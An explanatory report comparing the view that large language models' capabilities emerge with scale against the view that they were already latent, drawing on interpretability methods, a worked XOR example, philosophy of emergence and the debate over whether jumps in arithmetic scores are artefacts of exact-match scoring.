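# Whether the capabilities of large neural networks emerge or were present from the start

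## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

A large neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. Chat assistants use networks called language models, which developers train to predict the next word of a text. The finished models can also translate, write programs and do arithmetic. Some researchers think such capabilities are new properties of the whole network that arise as it grows. Others think the network or its parts already had them, and that growth, training or a well-chosen prompt only reveals them.

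The usual example is three-digit addition, which nobody programmed into any language model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 8% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for one with 175 billion. The smaller model may have lacked addition, or it may have had some form of it that the test missed. If it lacked addition, we still need to explain how more of the same kind of parts produced it.

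The first view is usually called emergence. The second has no settled name, so this report calls it the "manifestation view" for convenience. Part of the disagreement is over words, because people use "emergence" in at least three senses and "already there" in at least four.

### Weights, layers and training

A network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that programmers specify the algorithm that adjusts the weights but not the method for reaching an answer.

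Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design, each layer contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and its attention pattern measures how much each position draws on each of the others. The MLP transforms each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

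Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the vectors of the input tokens and $h'_k$ for the total midway through layer $k$, once the attention heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) It is tempting to read this as proof that a capability is a sum of shares, one per component. But every term takes the earlier total as its input, so a head in layer 10 may compute something quite different if a researcher alters layer 3. The outputs add up. The work that produces them depends on how the components follow one another.

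Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Each training step takes a batch of text, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, so if two runs differ only in their seed, any difference in their results is due to chance.

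Chance can affect whether and when a model acquires a capability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 checkpoints for each training run. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they took ten runs that differed only in their random seed and tested whether each model could continue a string that had begun to repeat. All ten runs learned to do this at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did. Successful runs learned it at different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Comparing one small model with one large one can therefore mislead, because the small one may have had an unlucky seed.

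### Testing what a component does

A component is any part of a network that a researcher chooses to study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Ablation is the crudest test. A researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average and measures what the model loses. If performance drops, the component was necessary for the behaviour, at least on those inputs. If performance holds up, the result shows little, because networks often have redundant pathways that may take over. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers leave it intact and overwrite everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so even a good circuit tends to leave some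 of it to be explained by the rest of the network.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run or checkpoint of a model into another. Baherwani and colleagues found the first checkpoint that solved a task and the one just before it, which failed. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time, and selected the 16 heads with the largest effect. With those 16 patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. The ability was therefore only partly present in the earlier checkpoint, because the rest of the network could already use the right attention patterns, but the patterns came from later in training.

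In every search for a hidden capability, the researcher's intervention adds something from outside, and a sceptic can always ask how much. This problem is most serious with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful probe may be computing the property itself. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a network with random weights to an algorithm of the researchers' choosing, so a capability that seems to be present in an untrained network may come from the mapping instead. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones.

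Steering intervenes more lightly. The researcher adds a fixed vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations at some layer:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

A common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activations on examples that don't show a behaviour from the average on examples that do. If adding $v$ shifts the output toward the behaviour, that direction has a causal influence on the behaviour. However, a vector that works on one task can fail on another, and the test doesn't show how the direction affects the behaviour.

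### What "emergence" means

In papers on language models, "emergence" mostly refers to a jump in ability. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), the most used definition comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. CSET points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the 2022 paper relies on both. By the wording alone, a professional player's basketball skill would be emergent because the player lacked it at the age of five. Wei and colleagues meant something narrower, a capability that appears at some scale and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training, which need not grow together.

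Other authors call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list analogical reasoning and legal reasoning among the examples. This sense describes the developers' intentions more than the network. It can't distinguish the two views, because someone who thinks addition was in the network from the start can agree that nobody put it there on purpose. CSET goes further and counts every ability of a deep network as emergent in a broad sense, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

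Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for a new level of description. In their sense, a system is emergent when it reorganises so that a few higher-level variables predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Their example is a fluid, whose flow can be predicted by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule or by using fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk quantities. Emergence in this sense does not require a jump. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the term, and they think most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with any of them.

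Either this sense or the first can apply without the other. A network's score might jump from 8% to 80% while its internal workings remain too complicated to summarise, or a compact internal method might form gradually while the score rises slowly.

Philosophers also distinguish strong from weak emergence. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their arrangement. It is weakly emergent if it does follow but is hard to derive without running the system. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, insists on this distinction and describes weakly emergent phenomena as unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. The strong notion is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes C. D. Broad's 1925 version, in which nobody could deduce the properties of the whole "even in theory" from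 complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called the weak kind "innocent" and found it commonplace in several sciences, including the modelling of neural networks.

Strong emergence plays almost no part in the dispute over networks. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every output by arithmetic, and CSET rules out strong emergence for deep learning. Kim (2024) agrees in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*. A single artificial neuron lacks the predictive capacity of the trained network, much as a single brick gives no shelter, but the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them fully determine what the network does. The dispute is over whether capabilities are weakly emergent or were, in some sense, there beforehand.

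### Four versions of "already there"

The manifestation view is really four claims, which people often run together. The capability is present

- (a) in the random starting weights, before any training;
- (b) in smaller models, which seem to lack it;
- (c) in a trained model, before a prompt or some other means brings it out;
- (d) as a fraction in each component.

Claim (a) is conceivable, though it sounds the oddest. Before training, a large network with random weights already contains an enormous number of smaller networks, any of which might happen to compute something useful. Training would then consist of selecting and strengthening the useful ones.

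Claim (b) has to mean that a small model can also do the task, given a better test or a better way of asking, because a large model does not contain the small one. They are separate networks from separate training runs. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can unlock capabilities "present but inaccessible in smaller models". The survey by Barez and colleagues reports related evidence that fine-tuning on a task moves the point at which the capability appears toward weaker models. The shift is regular enough to forecast success in models trained with up to four times more computation. This evidence supports (b), for models just short of the threshold, only if fine-tuning brings out capabilities the models already have rather than teaching them new ones.

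Of the four, (c) is the mildest, and most people who have used a chat assistant will have seen something like it. CSET's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which can make a model much better at mathematics with no further training. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) states (c) as a general "potentiality principle": the trained model already has the capacity for a task, and an intervention that is the same for every input is enough to make the model use it. Because the intervention never varies, any difference between the answers to two sums has to come from the model.

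Claim (d) treats a capability as an aggregative property, meaning one that is the sum of the parts' contributions and does not depend on how the parts are arranged. The mass of a pile of bricks is an example.

No author holds all four claims, and there is no reason anyone should. Claim (c) is compatible with emergence, because a model could abruptly gain a new ability to add in the middle of training but not show it until given the right prompt. Gröger and colleagues hold (c) and also report that the capacities they studied form during training, which is evidence against (a).

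### What each view predicts

In this comparison, a capability is what a network can do under a stated method of elicitation, as distinct from what it does on one prompt. Elicitation covers any means of getting a network to use a capability, including prompts, fine-tuning and changes to its activations. The method must be stated because, as CSET notes, tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Otherwise, a defender of (a), (b) or (c) could answer every failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked.

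| View | Model size (parameters) | Training time | Method of elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence as a jump | Scores stay near chance up to some size, then rise sharply and without warning from smaller models | No direct prediction; the counterpart is a sharp rise between checkpoints | Better prompts or fine-tuning do not rescue models below the threshold |
| Emergence as a new level of description | Internal organisation changes with size; scores may rise smoothly or sharply | At some stage a few higher-level variables begin to predict the behaviour | Changing those variables changes the output as the short description predicts |
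| (a) In the random starting weights | A large enough untrained network has it | Present at step 0; training selects or strengthens it | Picking out or reading off part of the untrained network is enough |
| (b) In smaller models | Small models have it in a weaker or less accessible form | No direct prediction | Finer scoring, better prompts or light fine-tuning reveals it in small models |
| (c) In the trained model, before elicitation | No direct prediction | Forms at some stage; from then on a suitable prompt or push brings it out | A small intervention works on inputs that played no part in finding it |
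| (d) A fraction in each component | Grows with the number of components, with no threshold | Grows gradually in every component | Each component alone yields a little, and removing one costs its share |

The claim that a capability jumps as models grow would be weaker if someone found a finer score on which small models improve steadily, and which could have been used to forecast the large model's success. Finding that nothing much shorter than the full list of weights predicts what a network does would cast doubt on the claim that the network has a new level of description.

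An elicitation method that fails on the untrained network and early checkpoints but succeeds on later ones would be strong evidence against (a). Finding that small models stay at chance under the same finer scores and fine-tuning that work on larger ones would count against (b). Comparing sizes this way requires several seeds at each size, given how much the Pythia runs differed.

Claim (c) fails wherever the elicitation has to supply the answer. Gröger and colleagues encountered this limit with a letter cipher whose key was arbitrary. Earlier training could not have determined the key, so the model had to learn it from the adaptation examples, even if it could already apply cipher keys in general.

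The damaging case for (d) is a pair of components that achieve nothing separately but succeed together. The repetition task in the Pythia models seems close to this. Baherwani and colleagues found that it needed both an attention head that attends to the previous token and another that copies.

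## Whether a whole can do what none of its parts can do

An old objection to emergence is that a whole cannot get from its parts what the parts lack. If that is right, cases like the two attention heads in the Pythia models can't be quite what they seem. A network that can add must have components that can add at least a little, and we would know without looking inside it that the ability was in some sense already there. People who make this objection may mean that "it emerged" explains nothing, that wholes cannot have new kinds of property, or that the parts cause everything the whole seems to cause. A network small enough to check by hand helps in assessing all three claims.

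### XOR in three units

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Let $\mathrm{step}(z)$ be 1 when $z$ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Then three units compute XOR:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$
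$$\text{output} = \mathrm{step}(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit $h_1$ computes OR (at least one input is 1) and $h_2$ computes AND (both are). The output unit gives 1 when $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off.

No single threshold unit can compute XOR. Suppose one could, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$. To give 0 on the input (0,0), it needs $b \le 0$. To give 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$. The unit must therefore output 1 on (1,1), where XOR is 0.

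Counting the inputs on which a unit agrees with XOR does not support claim (d), that each component has a fraction of the capability. $h_1$ agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs, but that doesn't give it three quarters of the capability. It computes OR, which coincides with XOR on those inputs. A unit that always outputs 0 agrees on two inputs without computing anything. Agreement also understates what $h_2$ contributes. On its own, $h_2$ agrees with XOR only on (0,0), one input fewer than the constant unit, yet it corrects the mistake $h_1$ makes on (1,1). Ablation doesn't produce sensible shares either. Setting $h_2$ to zero loses one right answer and setting $h_1$ to zero loses two, but setting both to zero also loses two, not three.

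The thresholds matter as much as the wiring. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that any number of purely linear layers merge into a single layer. Without its three step functions, the XOR network gives $(x_1+x_2-0.5) - (x_1+x_2-1.5) - 0.5$, which is 0.5 for every input.

### "It emerged" as an explanation

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, argues that "emergence" has the same fault as phlogiston and vitalism.

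1. An explanation of something should change what we expect to observe.
2. Everything above the level of quarks arises from the interaction of smaller things, so "it is emergent" is true of nearly everything and changes no expectation.
3. Therefore "it is emergent" explains nothing.

He compares it to saying that a market crash isn't a quark. He objects only to the noun, however. He accepts "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms" because the phrase refers to a specific theory, quantum electrodynamics, which we can judge on its merits. By the same standard, we can say that XOR emerges from three threshold units, as long as we also give the equations.

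*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post by DragonGod on the forum LessWrong, disputes premise 2. Under DragonGod's definition, calling a property emergent implies that no part has it to any degree, so finding a part that does would refute the claim. Calling a property emergent would then be like calling a sorting algorithm recursive, which narrows the search for the algorithm but doesn't tell a programmer how to write it.

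This seems right, but the definition is too broad. A commenter on the post objected that weighing more than a kilogram would then be an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much. Kistler raises the same problem about a person who weighs 70 kg in *The Material Mind*, a book on the philosophy of mind. Yudkowsky's conclusion would still hold under a better definition, because learning that no single neuron can add doesn't tell us how the network adds.

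The same complaint applies to the manifestation view. Saying that an ability "was latent in the network" doesn't explain the mechanism, and the same could be said of any ability. The claim becomes informative when someone specifies where the ability was, what form it took, and what would have shown that it was absent.

### Wimsatt's tests for a plain sum

To exclude cases like the 70 kg person, we need a way to tell a mere sum from a property that depends on organisation. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt provides one in *Aggregativity* (1997), which treats emergence as the failure of a property to be aggregative and sets four conditions that an aggregative property must meet. Roughly, the property must stay the same when the parts are swapped, change only in amount when parts are added or removed, stay the same when the parts are regrouped, and not depend on interactions among them.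 Kistler illustrates the conditions with a pile of stones, and the XOR network makes a good contrast.

| Test | Mass of a pile of stones | XOR in the three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two parts | Mass stays the same | If $h_1$ and $h_2$ exchange their connections to the output unit, the output is always 0 |
| Remove a part | Mass falls by the mass of that stone | Without $h_2$ the network computes OR; without $h_1$ it always gives 0 |
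| Regroup the parts | Weighing two smaller heaps and adding gives the same total | Running $h_1$ and $h_2$ with separate output units and adding the results gives OR |
| Look for interactions | Each stone adds the same amount whatever the others do | Turning on $h_2$ changes the output only when $h_1$ is on |

A property can pass some of the tests without being a plain sum. Kistler's example is a quartz crystal, which stays transparent after losing or exchanging a few molecules, although no single molecule is transparent. Similarly, redundant pathways in a network often hide the effect of an ablation, so a language model might keep an ability after losing any one of its attention heads even if the ability depends on how the heads work together. Interaction between parts doesn't prove emergence either. The stones in a pile attract one another by gravity, but Kistler still counts the pile's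 mass as aggregative.

Wimsatt adds that the conditions can hold to different degrees, and can hold for one way of dividing up a system but not for another. So anyone who says that a network's ability is, or isn't, a sum of contributions should specify the components. In a later paper, Wimsatt warns that approximations make systems look more aggregative than they are. A curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a researcher who models it as a line gets an aggregative model of a phenomenon that isn't aggregative. Even mass is only approximately aggregative, since a solid has slightly less mass than its atoms would have separately, because the atoms lose energy when they bind.

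### The ban on new properties

A more ambitious objection rules out emergence altogether.

1. A whole consists of its parts in some arrangement.
2. Arranging things cannot create a property of a new kind.
3. Therefore any property of the whole was already, to some degree, in the parts.

The XOR network is a counterexample to premise 2, at least if being able to compute a function counts as a property. Still, some philosophers have accepted a similar conclusion about consciousness. In 1890 William James described evolutionary thinkers who supposed that every atom had its own primordial atom of consciousness. The best-known recent argument is in Strawson's *Realistic Monism* (2006), which defends something close to panpsychism, the view that the existence of every concrete thing involves experience. The argument goes like this.

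1. Experience is real, and everything real and concrete is physical.
2. If Y emerges from X, something about X alone must be sufficient for Y and account for Y being as it is.
3. Nothing about wholly non-experiential matter could do this for experience.
4. Therefore the basic constituents of matter are not all wholly non-experiential.

Strawson's premise 2 rules out only "brute" emergence, where nothing about the parts accounts for the result, though he is often taken to forbid new properties in general. He grants that water is liquid although its molecules are not, and that eleven things that aren't cricket teams can make up a cricket team. We understand how liquidity arises because the same concepts (shape, mass, charge, motion) apply to the molecules and to the liquid. He thinks experience falls outside those concepts, and that getting it from non-experiential matter would be like making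 extended objects from points with no extension, which he rejects as absurd. Premise 3 relies heavily on that analogy, and he asks readers to tolerate his appeals to intuition.

Whatever its merits for consciousness, the argument does not support the manifestation view of capabilities. A single unit turns inputs into outputs, and so does a network that adds two numbers. A network that computes XOR fully meets premise 2, since we can trace each of its answers to the units and their connections. It is like Strawson's example of liquidity, which can be explained by molecules that are not themselves liquid.

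Thomas Nagel had reached panpsychism in 1979 from a broader premise, that the properties of a complex system, other than its relations to other things, derive from the properties of its constituents and the way they combine. Kistler replies that this premise is false if "derive" means "follow by logic alone". If deriving can also use laws of composition, which determine a property of the whole from the properties and relations of the parts, the premise is true but panpsychism no longer follows.

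The same ambiguity undermines the general ban. If what is "in the parts" covers only how each part behaves in isolation, then even weight isn't in the parts, because, as Kistler notes, we know only from experience that two 1 kg bags of flour weigh 2 kg together. If it also includes how the parts interact, then every property of the whole is in the parts, so the ban doesn't rule anything out.

### Mill, Broad and the laws of composition

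The early defenders of emergence made the opposite mistake of thinking that some properties of a whole could never be deduced from its parts alone. In 1843 John Stuart Mill separated joint effects that equal the sum of their causes' separate effects from those that don't. G. H. Lewes later named the two kinds "resultant" and "emergent". Mill also thought that nobody could ever deduce the laws of life from the laws of a living thing's ingredients. Broad similarly argued that even a "mathematical archangel" able to see atoms could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed samples of it.

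Quantum mechanics made that position hard to hold, because physicists began to derive chemical properties from general laws. Kistler works through the simplest case, the hydrogen molecular ion, which consists of two protons and one electron. A single expression determines its possible energies:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} - \frac{e^2}{r_1} - \frac{e^2}{r_2} + \frac{e^2}{R}$$

Here $p$ and $m$ are the electron's momentum and mass, and $e^2$ sets the strength of the electric force. The electron is at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from the protons, which are a distance $R$ apart. The lowest possible energy depends on $R$ and is smallest at one particular separation. Moving the protons closer together or further apart from there takes energy, so the molecule is stable.

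Neither a proton nor an electron has a bond length, and studying each one alone would not reveal the last three terms, which describe attraction and repulsion between pairs. But those terms come from general laws of electricity, and the molecule's stability follows from them. Kistler concludes that a property can be both emergent and reducible, and quotes Mario Bunge's remark that "explained emergence is still emergence". In the XOR network, the equation for the output unit serves as the law of composition.

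### Whether the whole does any of the work

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind (not the Kim whose 2024 paper compares neurons to bricks), raised a different problem. Even if wholes have properties of their own, those properties may never cause anything. His exclusion argument concerns mental properties, but it can be stated more generally.

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
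2. A higher-level property M depends on a physical base P but is distinct from it.
3. M can have effects only by bringing about physical events.
4. Any such event already has a sufficient cause in P.
5. Events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
6. Therefore M causes nothing.

In a language model, M might be the ability to add and P the weights and activations. The weights and activations determine every output, so the ability seems to have no effect of its own.

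The argument works only if M is something in addition to P, as premise 2 requires. The XOR network's ability to compute XOR just consists in its units being connected in that way, so there is no second cause to compete with the first. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, makes the related point that if all the causal powers of a higher-level thing belong to its base, the thing still exists and we have identified its powers, but it isn't an addition to the base.

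Jaegwon Kim himself accepted properties of this sort. He called a property "micro-based" if it consists in having certain parts, with certain properties, in certain relations. Kistler finds this too permissive, because it also covers the electrons of one billiard ball taken together with the nuclei of another, a collection with no powers of its own. He holds that a whole has real properties only if its parts interact. That restriction suits neural networks well, since a list of units without their connections would leave out what enables the network to compute.

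*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) describes emergent things as dependent on lower-level things yet to some extent autonomous, both causally and in what they are. At least part of that autonomy can be understood as what Kistler calls robustness. The temperature of a gas is robust because it can stay fixed while the speeds of the gas's molecules change constantly. Similarly, many different sets of weights could give a network that adds, so knowing that a network can add would let us predict its answers without knowing its weights. This makes the higher-level description useful without adding any new force to the network's arithmetic, so Jaegwon Kim's argument doesn't count against it.

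### Powers that manifest together

"Manifestation" also has a technical use among philosophers who study causal powers. A power is a feature of an object that makes it interact with other things as it does, and the power's manifestation is what the object has the power to do. For example, fragility manifests when a vase breaks, and solubility manifests when salt dissolves in water. Carruth gives a rough guide, though not a definition: an object has the power to do something if it would do it in suitable circumstances. A vase can therefore be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Capabilities are similar, because a network has them relative to a method of elicitation.

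Philosophers disagree about how powers operate. On one view, a stimulus sets off a power, which then produces the manifestation by itself. Claim (c) fits this view, with the prompt as the stimulus and the trained model as what has the power. On the rival view, a manifestation always requires two or more powers acting together, and none is merely the trigger. Salt, for example, dissolves in water because of both its crystal structure and the uneven electric charge of water molecules. On this view, a prompt would act together with the model's powers, and we would have to ask how much it contributes.

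They also disagree about whether one power can have several kinds of manifestation. Carruth shows that a reductionist benefits if it can, because new behaviour in a complex system then requires no new powers. The parts had powers directed toward that behaviour all along, and only this arrangement brought the right combination together. This is probably the most careful way of saying that a capability was "already there". If each power instead has just one manifestation and needs only a stimulus, new behaviour is evidence of a new power, and the same facts support emergence. Carruth concludes only that the choice of a theory of powers can prejudice the debate. It is hard to see what experiment on a network could settle that choice.

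But joint manifestation does not help claim (d). The salt doesn't contain half of the dissolving and the water the other half. Likewise, $h_2$'s power to switch off the output unit when $h_1$ is on is not a fraction of XOR. If we connect the same unit to a second output, it supplies the carry digit for adding two binary digits. In this sense almost any unit has the power to help compute almost any function, given the right partners. Such a power is too common to support (d), and it doesn't establish (a) either, since the partners may come from training.

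### Deriving the whole in practice

Even if the parts and their interactions determine the whole, the whole can be hard to work out from them. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that we could reconstruct the world from them. One example was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns inside out billions of times a second and so has no fixed orientation. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is too large to do this, so it keeps its left- or right-handed form. Anderson thought that each level of complexity has new properties, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

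On Bedau's account of weak emergence, a property of a whole is emergent if we can predict it from the parts only by simulation. Kistler objects that this test picks out the wrong cases. We can predict the chaotic swings of a double pendulum only by simulating them, but Kistler sees no stable new property there. A liquid that freezes into an ordered crystal does gain a stable new property, and we can predict that property without simulation.

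If researchers found a short method inside a network that predicts its answers, the network's ability would no longer count as weakly emergent under this test, because they could know its answers without running it. But by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the same discovery would be evidence that the ability is emergent.

Havlík applies Bedau's idea to language models. Each artificial neuron does a simple sum and applies a simple rule, while an ability such as recognising cats is spread over the weights rather than located in any one neuron or layer. Havlík sees no analytical way to infer the network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or the reverse, and concludes that the abilities are emergent and cannot be reduced to the components. The only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it.

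He supports this with the result that changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have the same effect on training as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. That is good evidence that we can't easily predict how a particular training run will turn out, but much weaker evidence about whether we can explain the network afterwards, when its weights are fixed and open to inspection.

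Havlík also rejects attempts to "demystify" emergence by finding mechanisms. In his view emergence was never mystical, and even a detailed description of every neuron's activity would not let us deduce the general ability. He is right that the ability need not be in any single neuron. No single threshold unit can compute XOR, but a network of them can, so a whole can have properties that its parts lack. A mechanism could still explain the ability, however. Describing $h_1$ and $h_2$ in isolation doesn't explain XOR, but adding their connections to the output unit does. The explanation for a network with billions of weights may be much longer. Yudkowsky is still right to demand a mechanism, and anyone who says that addition emerged in a language model should be able to say which components produce the sum and how they are connected.

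## Sudden jumps in arithmetic scores as models grow

The claim that addition emerged in language models originally rested on test scores, without evidence about the components that produced the sums. The scores mentioned earlier, 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion, come from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. Meanwhile, the loss on general text fell along a smooth curve that developers could extrapolate. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

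*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of similar cases as examples of emergent abilities. On its list, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The list also includes Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

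Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are not fixed. On 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored near chance, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, or benefited from splitting numbers into single digits. So the 13-billion threshold for addition probably depends as much on how OpenAI trained GPT-3 as on addition itself. This isn't evidence for claim (b), that small models already have the capabilities they seem to lack, because PaLM is a different network and GPT-3 may still have lacked the abilities.

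### How exact scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Arithmetic tests usually use exact match, which gives 1 point if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

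$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. The probability of getting a token right is then

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

which rises smoothly too. If an answer has $L$ tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

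| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match, 4 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1 |

$p$ rises by 0.1 from each row to the next. For a ten-token answer, the first step adds about 2 percentage points to the exact-match score and the last adds 24, though each step lowers the average number of wrong tokens by one.

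Small tests make the curve look sharper still. A model with $p = 0.6$ should get about 6 in every 1,000 ten-token answers right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero more than half the time, and a reader might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the usual jump for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they asked more questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and scores fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

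"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Multiple-choice grading gives a point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other, so a small shift in probability can turn a 0 into a 1. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer.

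The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, and a mistake in carrying can affect several digits at once. But the formula still gives a sense of how much the scoring matters. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits, GPT-3's scores of 8% and 80% correspond to values of $p$ of about 0.43 and 0.93. As the number of parameters grew thirteenfold, accuracy per digit would then have roughly doubled, which is a large improvement but not one that anybody would have called a phase transition, and the score would have risen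 tenfold as a result.

### What partial credit says about small models

I don't think it follows that small models could add all along, only less reliably, which would have supported claim (b). A simple made-up example shows why.

Suppose a model adds each column of digits correctly but never carries. For 4,127 + 2,315 it would answer 6,432 instead of 6,442, getting three of the four digits right. It would also correctly answer every sum that needs no carrying. These make up about 7% of random four-digit additions, so its score would be far above chance. The model has one of the skills needed for addition but entirely lacks another. Similarly, the OR unit in the XOR network agreed with XOR on three of the four inputs, but it wasn't computing a weak form of XOR.

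The smooth curves are good evidence that small models had something relevant to addition, even when they scored near zero. To tell whether they had the whole method in an unreliable form, we would need to know which sums they got right or what their components were doing. Changing the scoring method can't settle this, because the models' outputs stay the same.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". In these experiments, however, the parts are tokens of an answer, not components of a network. Token edit distance adds up errors across tokens regardless of the mechanism that produced them, so a smooth curve on that measure does not support claim (d), that each component holds a fraction of the capability.

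### Wei's reply

Jason Wei answers the criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his website. Someone who asks a chat assistant for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei sees little use in giving partial credit for 37, even though it is closer than −2.591. He agrees that a smooth measure would be very important if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but when he wrote the post he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

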